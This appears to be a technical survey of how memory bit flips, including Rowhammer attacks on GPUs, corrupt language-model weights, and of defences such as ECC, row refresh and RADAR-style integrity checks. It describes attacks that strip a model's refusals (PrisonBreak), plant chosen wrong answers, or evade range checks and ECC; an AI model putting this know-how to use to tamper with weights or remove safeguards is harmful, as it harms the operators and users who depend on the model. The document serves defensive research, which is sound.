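# Protecting Model Weights from Memory Corruption: Integrity Checks at Inference and Changes to Training

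## How memory errors change a model's weights

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets their values. A large language model has billions of weights, and two trained models of the same design differ almost entirely in the values of those weights. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file. Whoever runs the model loads that file into a computer's memory, where the weights stay during inference, the phase when the model answers requests.

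A bit flip occurs when a bit stored in memory changes from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without a write command. Cosmic radiation can cause one, and so can an attacker who runs the right program on the same machine. The effect of bit flips in a model's weights ranges from nothing measurable to a total loss of accuracy. In some experiments, the model still worked almost normally but no longer refused harmful requests.

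### Where the weights sit

During inference the weights usually sit in DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. A model that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) uses DRAM chips next to that processor. Many cards use GDDR memory, while some server cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the chips in layers. A model of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits, and the processor reads nearly all of them for each word of an answer. The weights are loaded into memory once and remain constant in normal operation (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, *Terminal Brain Damage*, 2019).

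A model's weights can become corrupted after they load correctly. An operator may check the file against the developer's published checksum, but a match only shows that the weights were correct at loading. If a bit in memory flips an hour later, the running copy is wrong even though the file on disk is still right. Unless the hardware detects the error, the processor uses the wrong value without any warning. The error then affects the computation for every user's requests until the operator reloads the model. Because the weights should stay fixed during inference, the correct value of every bit is known in advance, and the running copy can always be checked against it.

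### Two worked flips

How much a bit flip changes a weight depends on the number format and the bit's position. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the digits and the exponent sets the scale, as in scientific notation but with powers of two. For example, 0.002 is 1.024 × 2⁻⁹. The format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the exponent field holds 118, or 01110110 in binary. Flipping the leading bit changes the field to 11110110, or 246, and the number becomes 1.024 × 2¹¹⁹, about 6.8 × 10³⁵. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* to show why the top exponent bits matter so much more than the rest.

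The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Trained weights are mostly far smaller than 2, so flipping this bit in nearly any weight multiplies that weight by 2¹²⁸. Flipping a mantissa bit has a much smaller effect. In an example from Hong and colleagues, flipping a bit in the middle of the mantissa changes 0.15625 only in the sixth decimal place.

Language models mostly use 16-bit formats. One of them, bfloat16 (BF16), keeps all eight exponent bits, so the jump is as large as before. Half precision (FP16) has only five, so flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 65,536, turning about −0.11 into roughly −7,200.

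Quantized weights are stored as small integers, often of 8 or 4 bits, which limits how far one flipped bit can move them. The usual encoding, two's complement, gives the leading bit of an 8-bit integer the value −128 and the other seven bits the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is 00000101, and flipping its leading bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. To recover the actual weight, the software multiplies this integer by a step size that many weights share. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the step size so that the largest weight in a layer is stored as 127. Flipping the leading bit therefore moves a weight by 128 steps, slightly more than the size of the largest weight in its layer, and no other single flip moves it further. This limit does not apply to errors in the step sizes themselves, which are usually floating-point numbers. *Rotated Robustness*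 (Liu and Chen, 2026) points out that corrupting one step size changes a whole group of weights at once.

### Three sources of error

Random faults have physical causes. Liu and Chen name cosmic radiation and aggressive undervolting, which means running a chip below its rated voltage to save power. Such faults are equally likely to hit any bit, so a fault in a 32-bit weight has a one in 32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit.

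For years, the evidence suggested that random errors did little harm. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Liu and Chen found that random errors can occasionally do severe damage. They used software to flip random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three bits in every 10,000. In most of 500 trials the model stayed close to normal, but in 26 its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose above 100, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442. A single flipped bit could be enough to cause such a failure. They chose the error rate for the experiment, and it doesn't represent real hardware, since it puts well over 100,000 wrong bits into the model at once. The pattern of many harmless trials and a few ruinous ones does carry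 over, and averaging the results would hide the ruinous ones.

An attacker who can cause bit flips but cannot choose which bits flip has the same odds of doing damage with each flip as a random fault, such as one caused by a cosmic ray. Hong and colleagues call this attacker "blind". However, the attacker can also try again if the first flip does nothing.

The third source is an attacker, whom Hong and colleagues call "surgical", who chooses weight bits so that a few flips do great harm. This targeted bit-flip attack requires knowledge of the weights, which anyone can get if the model is openly published, and memory cells that will flip in the right places. Because the attacker looks for the rare flips that ruin a model, a defence that lowers the average damage of a flip may protect well against cosmic rays but poorly against this attack.

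### Rowhammer

Most of this research assumes that the attacker uses Rowhammer, a fault in DRAM by which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. DRAM cells leak charge, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Each access to a row slightly disturbs its neighbours, and enough accesses between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell until it reads as the opposite value. The attacker's program can therefore change the victim's data without accessing it, provided the two programs share memory chips, as programs of different customers may do on a rented cloud machine. Newer memory has tended to be more vulnerable. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) collects measurements in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit falls from 139,000 in DDR3, an older generation of memory, to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in one type of low-power memory. Only some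 cells flip, and each observed flip is at a particular location and in a particular direction (0 to 1 or 1 to 0), which limits the changes an attacker can make.

### The first results, on image classifiers

Hong and colleagues flipped bits one at a time, in software, in 19 image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. They tested every bit of every parameter in the eight smallest networks, but for the largest they sampled 20,000 parameters and tested only the top exponent bit. In most of the networks, between 40% and 50% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip made the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. All 19 networks had at least one parameter where a single flip made the network lose more than 90% of its accuracy.

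About half of the weights are vulnerable because these networks mostly pass their intermediate results through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the huge result continues through the network, but when it makes a negative weight enormous, ReLU tends to replace the result with zero. Hong and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU with a function that lets negative numbers through, and the vulnerable share of weights in a small digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%. Storing the weights as low-precision numbers reduced the share in such classifiers to 1 or 2%.

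Rakin and colleagues found that quantization protected ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, against random bit flips but not against deliberately chosen ones. They flipped bits in software, in a version of the network whose quantized weights took up 93 million bits. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen flips chosen using the network's gradients, the quantities that training uses to determine which weights matter, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. In the floating-point version of the network, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked weight was enough to do the same.

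### GPU memory and language models

These experiments were simulations or tests on CPU memory, but most models run on GPUs. Lin and colleagues produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested, and used four of them against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. One flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other four networks also fell to about 0.1%.

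These results match the worked examples. Two of the four usable flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and both caused severe damage. The other two hit the mantissa and barely changed the average accuracy of the five networks, which went from 71.26% to 71.24%. With 32-bit weights, none of the available flips lined up with the top exponent bit, and the damage was limited. Each published figure is the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to bring the average loss above 99%. The attack was only partly targeted, since the attacker knew the position of the bit within the weight but left the choice of weight to chance.

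Lin and colleagues saw no flips on two other GPUs, an RTX 3080 and an A100, and can only guess at the reasons. They had error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory hardware detect and repair some errors. It would have repaired every flip they found, though it somewhat reduces speed and capacity. These findings are less reassuring now that Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, have obtained far more flips on four NVIDIA GPUs and carried out attacks with ECC on.

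Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, found that one flipped bit can ruin a language model's accuracy, even though language models have many times more weights than these classifiers and some researchers expected the redundancy to protect them. In software, they searched seven models for single bits whose flip would push accuracy below chance on two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of judging the sentiment of film reviews. They allowed only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so a simple check for absurd values would miss them. Every model had such bits in BF16, and flipping one reduced accuracy to zero. Because guessing on a two-choice test would score above zero, the damaged models probably produced no usable answers. When only the 8-bit weights were open to attack, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the others took between three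 and seven. The 8-bit models also had fewer bits that could do this damage alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on the knowledge test, the search found 52 in BF16 and two among the 8-bit weights.

*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that removes a model's refusals, a change that is harder to notice than nonsensical output. With 5 to 25 bit flips made in software, ten models complied with 80 to 98% of a set of harmful requests. The current version of the paper adds a test in real memory, on an A6000 GPU with ECC off. The attackers had only ten flippable bits and used two of them repeatedly to change different weights. The five models they tested still complied with 69 to 91% of the requests. The attack needed 22 flips on average, compared with 18 when it was unconstrained, so the scarcity of flippable cells gave little protection against it.

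The attack also did not depend entirely on knowing the exact weights. Bit positions found in Tulu 3 before its last stage of training had a 70% success rate on the finished model. Between two Qwen2 models of different sizes, the success rate was only 16%. A company that fine-tunes a public model gets some protection from keeping the result private, though perhaps less than it expects.

*TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) describes a still narrower attack, which makes a model answer particular questions with wrong answers chosen by the attacker. The attack needed fewer than 50 bit flips and did much less harm to unrelated answers than earlier attacks had. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but answers other questions correctly. The paper assumes that the attacker can use Rowhammer to flip the bits.

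*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit in a running machine's memory, which took as little as 31.7 seconds, cut a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The paper gives the attack's frequency as 464.3 times per second. If that figure counts memory accesses, only about 30 fit between two refreshes 64 milliseconds apart, but the measurements above required thousands. The figure may mean something else, but as it stands, the paper is weak evidence about real hardware. Its finding that single bits can matter agrees with simulations that others have run more carefully.

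| Attack | Language models | Flips | Effect | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBFA, Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 1.7B to 14B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | 1; up to 7 in some 8-bit cases | Accuracy below chance | Software |
| PrisonBreak, Coalson and colleagues | Ten models from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2 families | 5 to 25 | 80 to 98% of harmful requests answered | Software |
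| PrisonBreak, Coalson and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | 19 to 25 | 69 to 91% of harmful requests answered | Real GPU memory, ECC off |
| TFL, Guo and colleagues | Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models | Under 50 | Chosen wrong answers to chosen questions | Software |
| Yan and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek models | 1 | Errors, weaker reasoning or harmful output | Real memory claimed; doubtful |

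A software experiment shows what would happen if a given bit flipped, but not whether an attacker could flip that bit on a given machine. For language models, the second PrisonBreak row is the only solid evidence in the table on whether an attacker could do so.

### Measures of damage

Three measures recur in the literature on defences. The relative accuracy drop is the accuracy lost to corruption, divided by the accuracy before it:

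relative accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

In the GPUHammer experiment, ResNet50's relative drop in accuracy was (80.26 − 0.08) / 80.26, or 99.9%. A fall from 60% to 54% is a drop of six percentage points but a relative drop of 10%.

An erratic parameter is a weight with at least one bit that, when flipped, causes a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%. The term comes from Pranto and colleagues; Hong and colleagues had earlier counted the same weights as "vulnerable parameters". The count shows how many such weights a network has, but not how likely a flip is to cause such a drop, because a weight is erratic even if only one of its 32 bits can cause it.

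When an attacker chooses which bits to flip, a suitable measure of damage is the number of flips needed to reduce the model to chance accuracy. Chance is 10% for a test with ten equally common classes and 0.1% for one with a thousand. The number of flips varies from run to run because the search for bits depends on the sample of images it uses. Rakin and colleagues needed 7, 10, 10, 12 and 17 flips in five runs against one small 8-bit classifier. Studies also stop counting at different points, so flip counts from two papers are comparable only if their stopping rules agree. Pranto and colleagues count flips until accuracy has fallen by more than 90% of its starting value. For a ten-class network that starts at 92% accuracy, that is almost the same as chance, but a thousand-class network that starts at 76% still has 7.6% accuracy at that point, far above chance.

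All three measures are based on accuracy, so they can miss an attack on a model's refusals. When Coalson and colleagues flipped 25 bits in Llama 2 7B, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 86.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 52.2% to 50.3%. That is a relative drop of under 4%, too small to meet the 10% criterion.

### Where a defence can act

Defences against bit flips can be built into the machine that runs the model or into the model itself. The machine's memory can resist or repair flips, and its software can run integrity checks, which test whether the weights of a model in service still match those that were deployed. These defences leave the model unchanged and try to ensure that the processor uses the correct weights. A developer can also train the model, or transform its weights after training, so that fewer bits are critical and an attacker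 needs more flips to do the same damage. Such a model does not detect wrong bits and keeps running with them, but they do less harm if the method works.

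## Error correction and row protection in the memory chips

Memory hardware can use error-correcting codes to repair a bit flip when the processor next reads the data. Several kinds of row protection try to prevent flips by refreshing or moving a row of cells before they lose too much charge. Because these methods work on any data, most of them give an unimportant bit the same protection as a bit whose flip can ruin the model.

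### How SECDED works

SECDED corrects one wrong bit and detects two in each protected block. It builds on the parity check, which adds a check bit to a group of bits so that the group contains an even number of 1s. If one bit in the group flips, the number of 1s becomes odd and the check fails, but the failure doesn't show which bit flipped. In 1950, Richard Hamming published a solution that uses several overlapping groups, so that each position in the block belongs to a different combination of them. The pattern of failed checks, called the syndrome, gives the position of a single wrong bit.

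A small version of the code protects four data bits with four check bits. For example, a 4-bit quantized weight with the value 5 has the bits 0101, where the leading bit counts for −8 and the others for 4, 2 and 1. The data bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit block, and the check bits into positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. The full block is 01001011.

| Check | Positions covered | Bits in those positions | Contribution to the syndrome if the check fails |
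|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Overall | 1 to 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | None; fails if the number of flips is odd |

Every group contains an even number of 1s, so all four checks pass. Each time the processor reads the block, the hardware repeats them.

Suppose position 3 flips, which turns the weight from 5 into −3. Checks A and B fail and check C passes, so the syndrome is 1 + 2 = 3. The overall check also fails, which means the number of flips is odd. The hardware treats this as a single flip, flips position 3 back, and delivers the correct weight.

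Now suppose the bits at positions 3 and 5 both flip. Check A covers both, so the two changes cancel out and it passes. Checks B and C fail, giving a syndrome of 6. The overall check passes because two flips leave the total even. Failed checks with an even total mean that two bits are wrong, but flips at positions 2 and 4, 1 and 7, or 6 and 8 would give the same result. The hardware can't determine which two bits flipped, so it reports an uncorrectable error.

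The code cannot correct three flips, here at positions 3, 5 and 7. Check A covers all three positions, so it fails. Checks B and C cover two each, so they pass. The overall check fails. A single flip at position 1 would produce the same pattern, so the hardware flips the bit at position 1, which was correct. All the checks now pass, but the data bits are 1000 and the weight is −8 instead of 5. The hardware counts this as a successful correction.

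SECDED relies on three flips in one block being extremely unlikely. That is reasonable for cosmic rays, which rarely hit the same small block several times before the system repairs it, but much less safe against an attacker who can cause thousands of flips.

### What ECC costs on a GPU

Four check bits for four data bits would double the memory a model needs. Larger blocks need proportionally fewer check bits, because each additional one roughly doubles the number of positions the syndrome can identify. NVIDIA does not disclose the code its GPUs use. GPUThor (Lin et al.) inferred the code's layout from the behaviour of an A6000, concluding that the card stores two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, each protecting 16 of those bytes. One piece of evidence was that the card sometimes corrected two flips within the same 32 bytes, which a single SECDED code could not do.

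The inferred layout cannot provide full SECDED protection, because eight check bits can cover at most 120 data bits and 16 bytes hold 128. Either a few combinations of two flips go undetected or the real code differs from the inferred one.

The check bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes. Protecting 16 gigabytes of model weights takes 1 gigabyte of check bytes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured a slowdown of up to 10% for machine learning inference on the same card. At the full slowdown, an operator needs about a tenth more GPU time to answer the same number of requests.

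### Refreshing rows before they flip

Ordinary refreshes follow a fixed schedule, which in GDDR6 memory reaches every row within 32 milliseconds. Protections against Rowhammer add refreshes for rows whose neighbours have been accessed unusually often.

Target row refresh (TRR) does this inside the memory chip. The chip samples the rows that programs access, keeps a short list of those accessed often and refreshes their neighbours. The memory manufacturer has to build it in, but the processor and software need no changes. The tracker in the GPU memory that Lin and colleagues studied holds about 16 entries, while each bank (a section of the chip that operates independently) of an A6000 has about 64,000 rows. An attacker can therefore overload the tracker so that it misses the row used in the attack. Lin and colleagues also found that TRR on these cards acts much less often than earlier researchers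 had assumed. All the Rowhammer flips on the A6000 occurred in memory that had TRR.

Refresh management (RFM) also involves the memory controller, the circuit on the processor that sends commands to the memory. The controller counts accesses to each bank and, after a set number, gives the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. The chip must still identify those rows, so a poor tracker remains a problem even with the extra time. Both the chip and the controller must support RFM. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include it, but that studies indicate CPUs with DDR5 controllers have yet to implement it.

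Per-row activation counting (PRAC) replaces the short list with a counter for every row, so an attacker can no longer hide one busy row among many others. Each time a row opens, the chip increases that row's counter. When the counter reaches a limit, the chip signals the controller to pause normal traffic and uses the time to refresh the neighbouring rows. The limit has to be well below the number of accesses that can flip a bit. On the four GPUs that Lin and colleagues attacked, the minimum ranged from 12,300 to 15,800 accesses.

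PRAC requires changes to the memory chip, which must store and update the counters, and to the controller, which must respond to the signal. Lin and colleagues recommend both RFM and PRAC for GPUs, but note that researchers have yet to explore the speed, bandwidth and storage overheads of such hardware defences on GPUs.

### Swapping and locking rows that hold weights

Moving data can also interrupt an attack, because an attacker who has accessed one row thousands of times has to start again if the victim's data moves elsewhere. General row-swapping proposals track heavily accessed rows and move them to random locations. In 2023, two proposals adapted the idea to neural networks by starting from the rows that hold the weights.

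*DNN-Defender*, by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, tracks a list of important rows instead of counting accesses. The model's owner first searches the quantized network, much as an attacker would, for the bits that would do the most damage if flipped. The memory then regularly swaps the rows containing those bits with other rows. Each swap recharges the cells and moves the data away from the row an attacker may have been accessing. The system needs memory that can copy rows internally, a controller that schedules the swaps, and software that supplies the list. The researchers tested the design in simulation on image classifiers and reported that it made targeted attacks no more effective than random flips, without reducing accuracy.

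*DRAM-Locker*, from an overlapping team, locks the rows next to the weights so that an attacker cannot make the repeated accesses that Rowhammer requires. When a legitimate program needs data in a locked row, the memory first swaps the data to another location. The controller must check each access against a table of locked rows, and the memory must support the swaps. The researchers again reported that targeted attacks on image classifiers did no better than random ones.

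Both results are harder to apply to large language models. DNN-Defender depends on its list including the bits that an adaptive attacker would choose after finding the first ones protected. A list based on lost accuracy could also omit the bits that control refusals, because an attacker can change those with little effect on accuracy. DRAM-Locker locks the rows next to the weights, but when a model fills most of a GPU's memory, those rows mostly hold weights too, and the processor needs nearly all of them for every word. Locking them would force constant swaps.

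### The advice to enable ECC

Operators cannot add PRAC or row swapping to cards they already own, but many can turn on ECC. In July 2025, after GPUHammer flipped bits in an A6000 with ECC off, NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covers workstation and data centre products from seven families, from Volta to Blackwell. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* describes the step as a precaution.

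The advice suited the attacks known at the time. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, so two flips in the same 16-byte block were very unlikely. In 2026, GeForge produced 18 flips per gigabyte on the same type of card, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758. These three attacks could take control of the whole machine, but their flip counts were still low enough for ECC to handle.

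Sims writes that ECC could only slow the attacks he describes, but Lin and colleagues state that enabling it stopped all four attacks that preceded GPUThor. A rough calculation supports Lin and colleagues, at least for the A6000. If N flips land at random among B blocks, about N²/(2B) blocks receive two. A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks of 16 bytes, so 758 flips per gigabyte would produce about 0.004 double flips per gigabyte, or 0.2 on the entire 48-gigabyte card.

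This protection can disappear quickly as the number of flips rises. In the same formula, the number of double flips grows with the square of N, so an attack that causes 100 times as many flips causes 10,000 times as many double flips.

### GPUThor

GPUThor, published in August 2026, raised the rate to between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. Lin and colleagues tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, attacking four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. ECC was off in this part of the study. They then counted the 16-byte blocks that contained more than one flip, to estimate how many multi-bit errors ECC would have had to handle.

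| Card | Flips in four banks | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips found | Double flips expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 10 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 10 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 266 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 49 |

The last column applies the formula above to the measured flips. Its values are close to the counts on all four cards, so the total number of flips explains most of the double flips. The attackers did not need to aim two flips at the same block. Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips, which SECDED can detect but not correct, and two triple flips, both on the A5000, which it may miscorrect.

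The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that these errors were recorded with ECC on and that the attack took over the host computer from all four cards despite ECC. The paper supports a narrower claim, because the researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000. The A4000, A4500 and A5000 were rented cloud cards on which they could not enable it.

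On that card with ECC on, attacks on four banks caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error. The detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each one stopped every program on the GPU and required a reset. At an estimated 0.3 hours per recovery, repeated attacks would make the machine unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. For someone running a model, ECC would have turned most of these errors into outages instead of wrong answers.

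The outage did not begin immediately, however. Programs already running on the GPU continued for up to ten milliseconds after the card detected the error, and they could read the corrupted data during that time. The correction circuit sometimes made the corruption worse, because it attempted a repair even when it had detected an error that it could not correct. After these attempts, blocks with a detected error had about five wrong bits on average and as many as 13.

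The card also retires a row after an uncorrectable error and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares. After 18 hours of attacks, one bank had used all of them, and the card set a flag marking it as defective. Replacing rows deals with a few worn-out cells, but an attacker can find more weak rows than there are spares.

The silent error followed the same pattern as the three-flip example in the small code. The card treated three wrong bits as one correctable error and flipped a fourth. The card counts such an error as corrected, although The Next Web writes that it leaves no trace. An operator would see one more correction and no sign that it had gone wrong. An integrity check on the weights could still find the change, because the value in memory would no longer match the deployed one.

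Lin and colleagues used both the detected and the silent errors to take control of the host computer, but they did not attack a model's weights with ECC on. A silent attack on the weights would require three flips in one block, and the resulting four wrong bits would have to fall where they harm the model. One suitable block might be enough to destroy accuracy, because many models have single bits that can do so. An attack on refusals that needs about 20 chosen flips would be much harder if each one had to come from a rare triple error. On this evidence, ECC still makes targeted attacks considerably harder, although it no longer rules them out.

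The Next Web gives 15 November 2026 as the planned release date for the attack code. Its release would let other researchers test more cards and also reduce attackers' work.

### Cards that showed no flips

Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, an A30 with HBM2, or several cards from the newer Ada generation, including the L4 and L40, which use GDDR6. They tested one gigabyte on each of these cards. Memory type alone does not explain the results, since the A10 also showed no flips even though it is an Ampere card with GDDR6.

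Lin and colleagues suggest that the cards may have different versions of TRR, and that some GDDR6X chips may use RFM. Another attack could still succeed where theirs failed. On the A6000, GPUHammer produced 22 flips and GPUThor produced 57,247 in the same banks, so a low count can reflect the limits of the attack as much as the strength of the memory.

The Next Web adds GDDR7 to the memory types on which the researchers found no bit flips, but the paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested. GDDR7 and newer HBM have ECC inside the memory chip, which can hide single-bit flips. Researchers have already caused multi-bit errors in DDR5 memory with similar protection.

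It is also unclear how well data centre cards are protected. The A100 and later server GPUs can often confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so one customer's crash need not stop other customers' work. But their codes are only about as strong as SECDED, so three flips in a block could go undetected. This would matter only if someone could cause enough flips in the cards' memory, which the GPUThor experiments did not show.

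### NVIDIA's August 2026 notice

NVIDIA responded with Security Notice 5873, which The Next Web dates to 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, summarised the notice for its site administrators. NVIDIA still advises customers to enable ECC on every GPU that supports it, but ECC is now one of several layers of protection and not a complete solution. A driver update does not fully fix the problem either, because the fault is in the hardware.

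The notice also recommends an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which restricts the parts of the computer's main memory that a GPU can access. This makes it harder for an attacker to move from the GPU to the rest of the machine, but it does not protect weights stored in the GPU's own memory, where the flips occur. The notice's advice to review which customers share a GPU and to use data centre products where security matters most is more relevant to the weights. The Next Web reports that the researchers go further, advising against sharing a physical GPU between customers who do not trust each other.

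NVIDIA also tells operators to monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row replacements. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack before two or three flips occur in the same block. The alarm has to be prompt because Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops increasing after a few thousand. With ECC off, the A6000 produced about 1,500 flips an hour under the most effective conditions, so an attack at that rate could bring the counter to that point within hours. Row replacements are less useful for warning of silent corruption, since only detected uncorrectable errors trigger them.

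### Codes that correct more, or correct less

One response to multi-bit errors is a stronger code. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, a type of ECC for servers that can correct errors across an entire memory chip. Chipkill needs more storage and bandwidth than SECDED, and this overhead is particularly high on GPUs because of how they connect to their memory.

NVIDIA researchers looked for a cheaper option in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2022). They exposed GPU memory to a beam of high-energy neutrons and found that errors affecting several bits tended to follow local patterns. Codes designed around those patterns reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. The gain might be smaller against Rowhammer, because the flips in the GPUThor experiments were spread almost randomly across blocks. A code designed for clusters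 of radiation errors could therefore miss many of the combinations an attacker produces.

In a neural network, a code can also limit the size of an error instead of restoring every bit, as RangeGuard, a design from 2026, does. Suppose every weight in a layer should lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If a bit flip turns 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵, hardware that enforces the range can replace the result with zero, which leaves the weight wrong by only 0.002.

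Bounding errors in this way helps most with floating-point weights and the step sizes of quantized ones. It also suits random faults better than targeted attacks. In the SBFA experiments, the single flips that ruined language models all left the changed weight within its layer's normal range. To stop those flips, a code would have to keep each weight close to its original value, because the layer's range is too wide a limit.

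## Checksums and authentication codes over the weights

An integrity check recomputes a short value from the weights in memory and compares it with a reference signature of the weights the operator deployed. It can therefore detect a flip that leaves a weight within its layer's normal range, or a weight that ECC miscorrects. A strong check detects almost any flip, harmful or not. The difficulties are overhead, because a large model has many gigabytes to read, and timing, because the weights can change between the check and their use.

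### Verification at loading and during inference

Load-time verification checks that the operator has the file the developer published. The developer signs a cryptographic hash of the file, and the operator recomputes the hash once and compares the two. A hash is a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. This check guards against a tampered download or a damaged disk. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. An operator can accept that delay at start-up but not for every request.

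Run-time verification checks that the weights in memory are still correct, so it has to continue for as long as the model is in service. It often needs its own reference signatures, because serving software may convert the weights to another format or split them among several GPUs, and the bytes in memory then no longer match the hash of the file.

Most run-time designs follow the same steps. Before deployment, the owner divides the weights into groups or layers, computes a reference signature for each, and stores the signatures where an attacker cannot change them. During inference, the machine recomputes the signatures from the weights in memory and compares them with the stored ones. If they don't match, it has to recover, usually by reloading the model. Copying 70 gigabytes of weights takes at least two seconds at 32 gigabytes per second, the speed Spoczynski and Melara give for a current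 link between CPU and GPU.

### RADAR's two-bit signatures

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed a check with low enough overhead to run on every weight as it arrives from memory. They first studied the gradient-guided search for damaging bits that Rakin, He and Fan had published in 2019. In 100 attacks of ten flips each on an 8-bit ResNet-18, 913 of the 1,000 flips hit a weight's leading bit, and most of the affected weights were small. On ResNet-20, a smaller classifier, every flip hit the leading bit. The check's signature therefore concentrates on that bit.

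The simplest signature for a group of weights is their sum. For example, the eight 8-bit weights 12, −7, 33, 5, −20, 8, 1 and −4 add up to 28. If the leading bit of 5 flips, the weight becomes −123 and the sum falls by 128 to −100, which reveals the error. If the leading bit of −7 also flips, that weight becomes 121 and the sum returns to 28, so the check misses both errors.

RADAR keeps only two bits of the sum M:

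S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. Each flip of a leading bit changes M by 128, so S_B changes whenever an odd number of leading bits flip. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B. In the example, both bits of the reference signature are 0. Flipping the leading bit of 5 alone changes M to −100 and both signature bits to 1. If the leading bits of 5 and 12 flip together, M is −228, so S_A is 1 and S_B is 0. The flips in 5 and −7 still cancel, so both signature bits stay at 0.

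Masking makes it harder for an attacker to choose such a pair. A secret 16-bit key for each layer determines whether the machine adds or subtracts each weight. If the machine subtracts −7, 8 and −4 and adds the other five weights, the masked sum is 12 + 7 + 33 + 5 − 20 − 8 + 1 + 4 = 34, and both signature bits are 0. Changing 5 to −123 lowers the sum by 128. Changing −7 to 121 lowers it by another 128, because the machine subtracts that weight. The masked sum is then −222, which changes S_A to 1 and reveals the attack.

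With another key, the same pair could still go undetected. If the key adds both weights or subtracts both, flips in opposite directions cancel as before. If it adds one and subtracts the other, two flips in the same direction cancel, although the plain sum would have revealed them. With a random key, any two leading-bit flips in one group have a 50% chance of going undetected. Masking therefore doesn't detect more pairs on average, but it prevents the attacker from choosing a pair that is certain to go undetected.

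RADAR interleaves the weights, forming each group from weights that lie some distance apart, so two flips are less likely to fall in the same group. If 128 weights are split into eight groups, one group might contain the weights at positions 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The neighbouring weights −7 and 5 then belong to different groups, each with one flip, and S_B reveals both. The owner can vary the spacing from layer to layer and keep it secret, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

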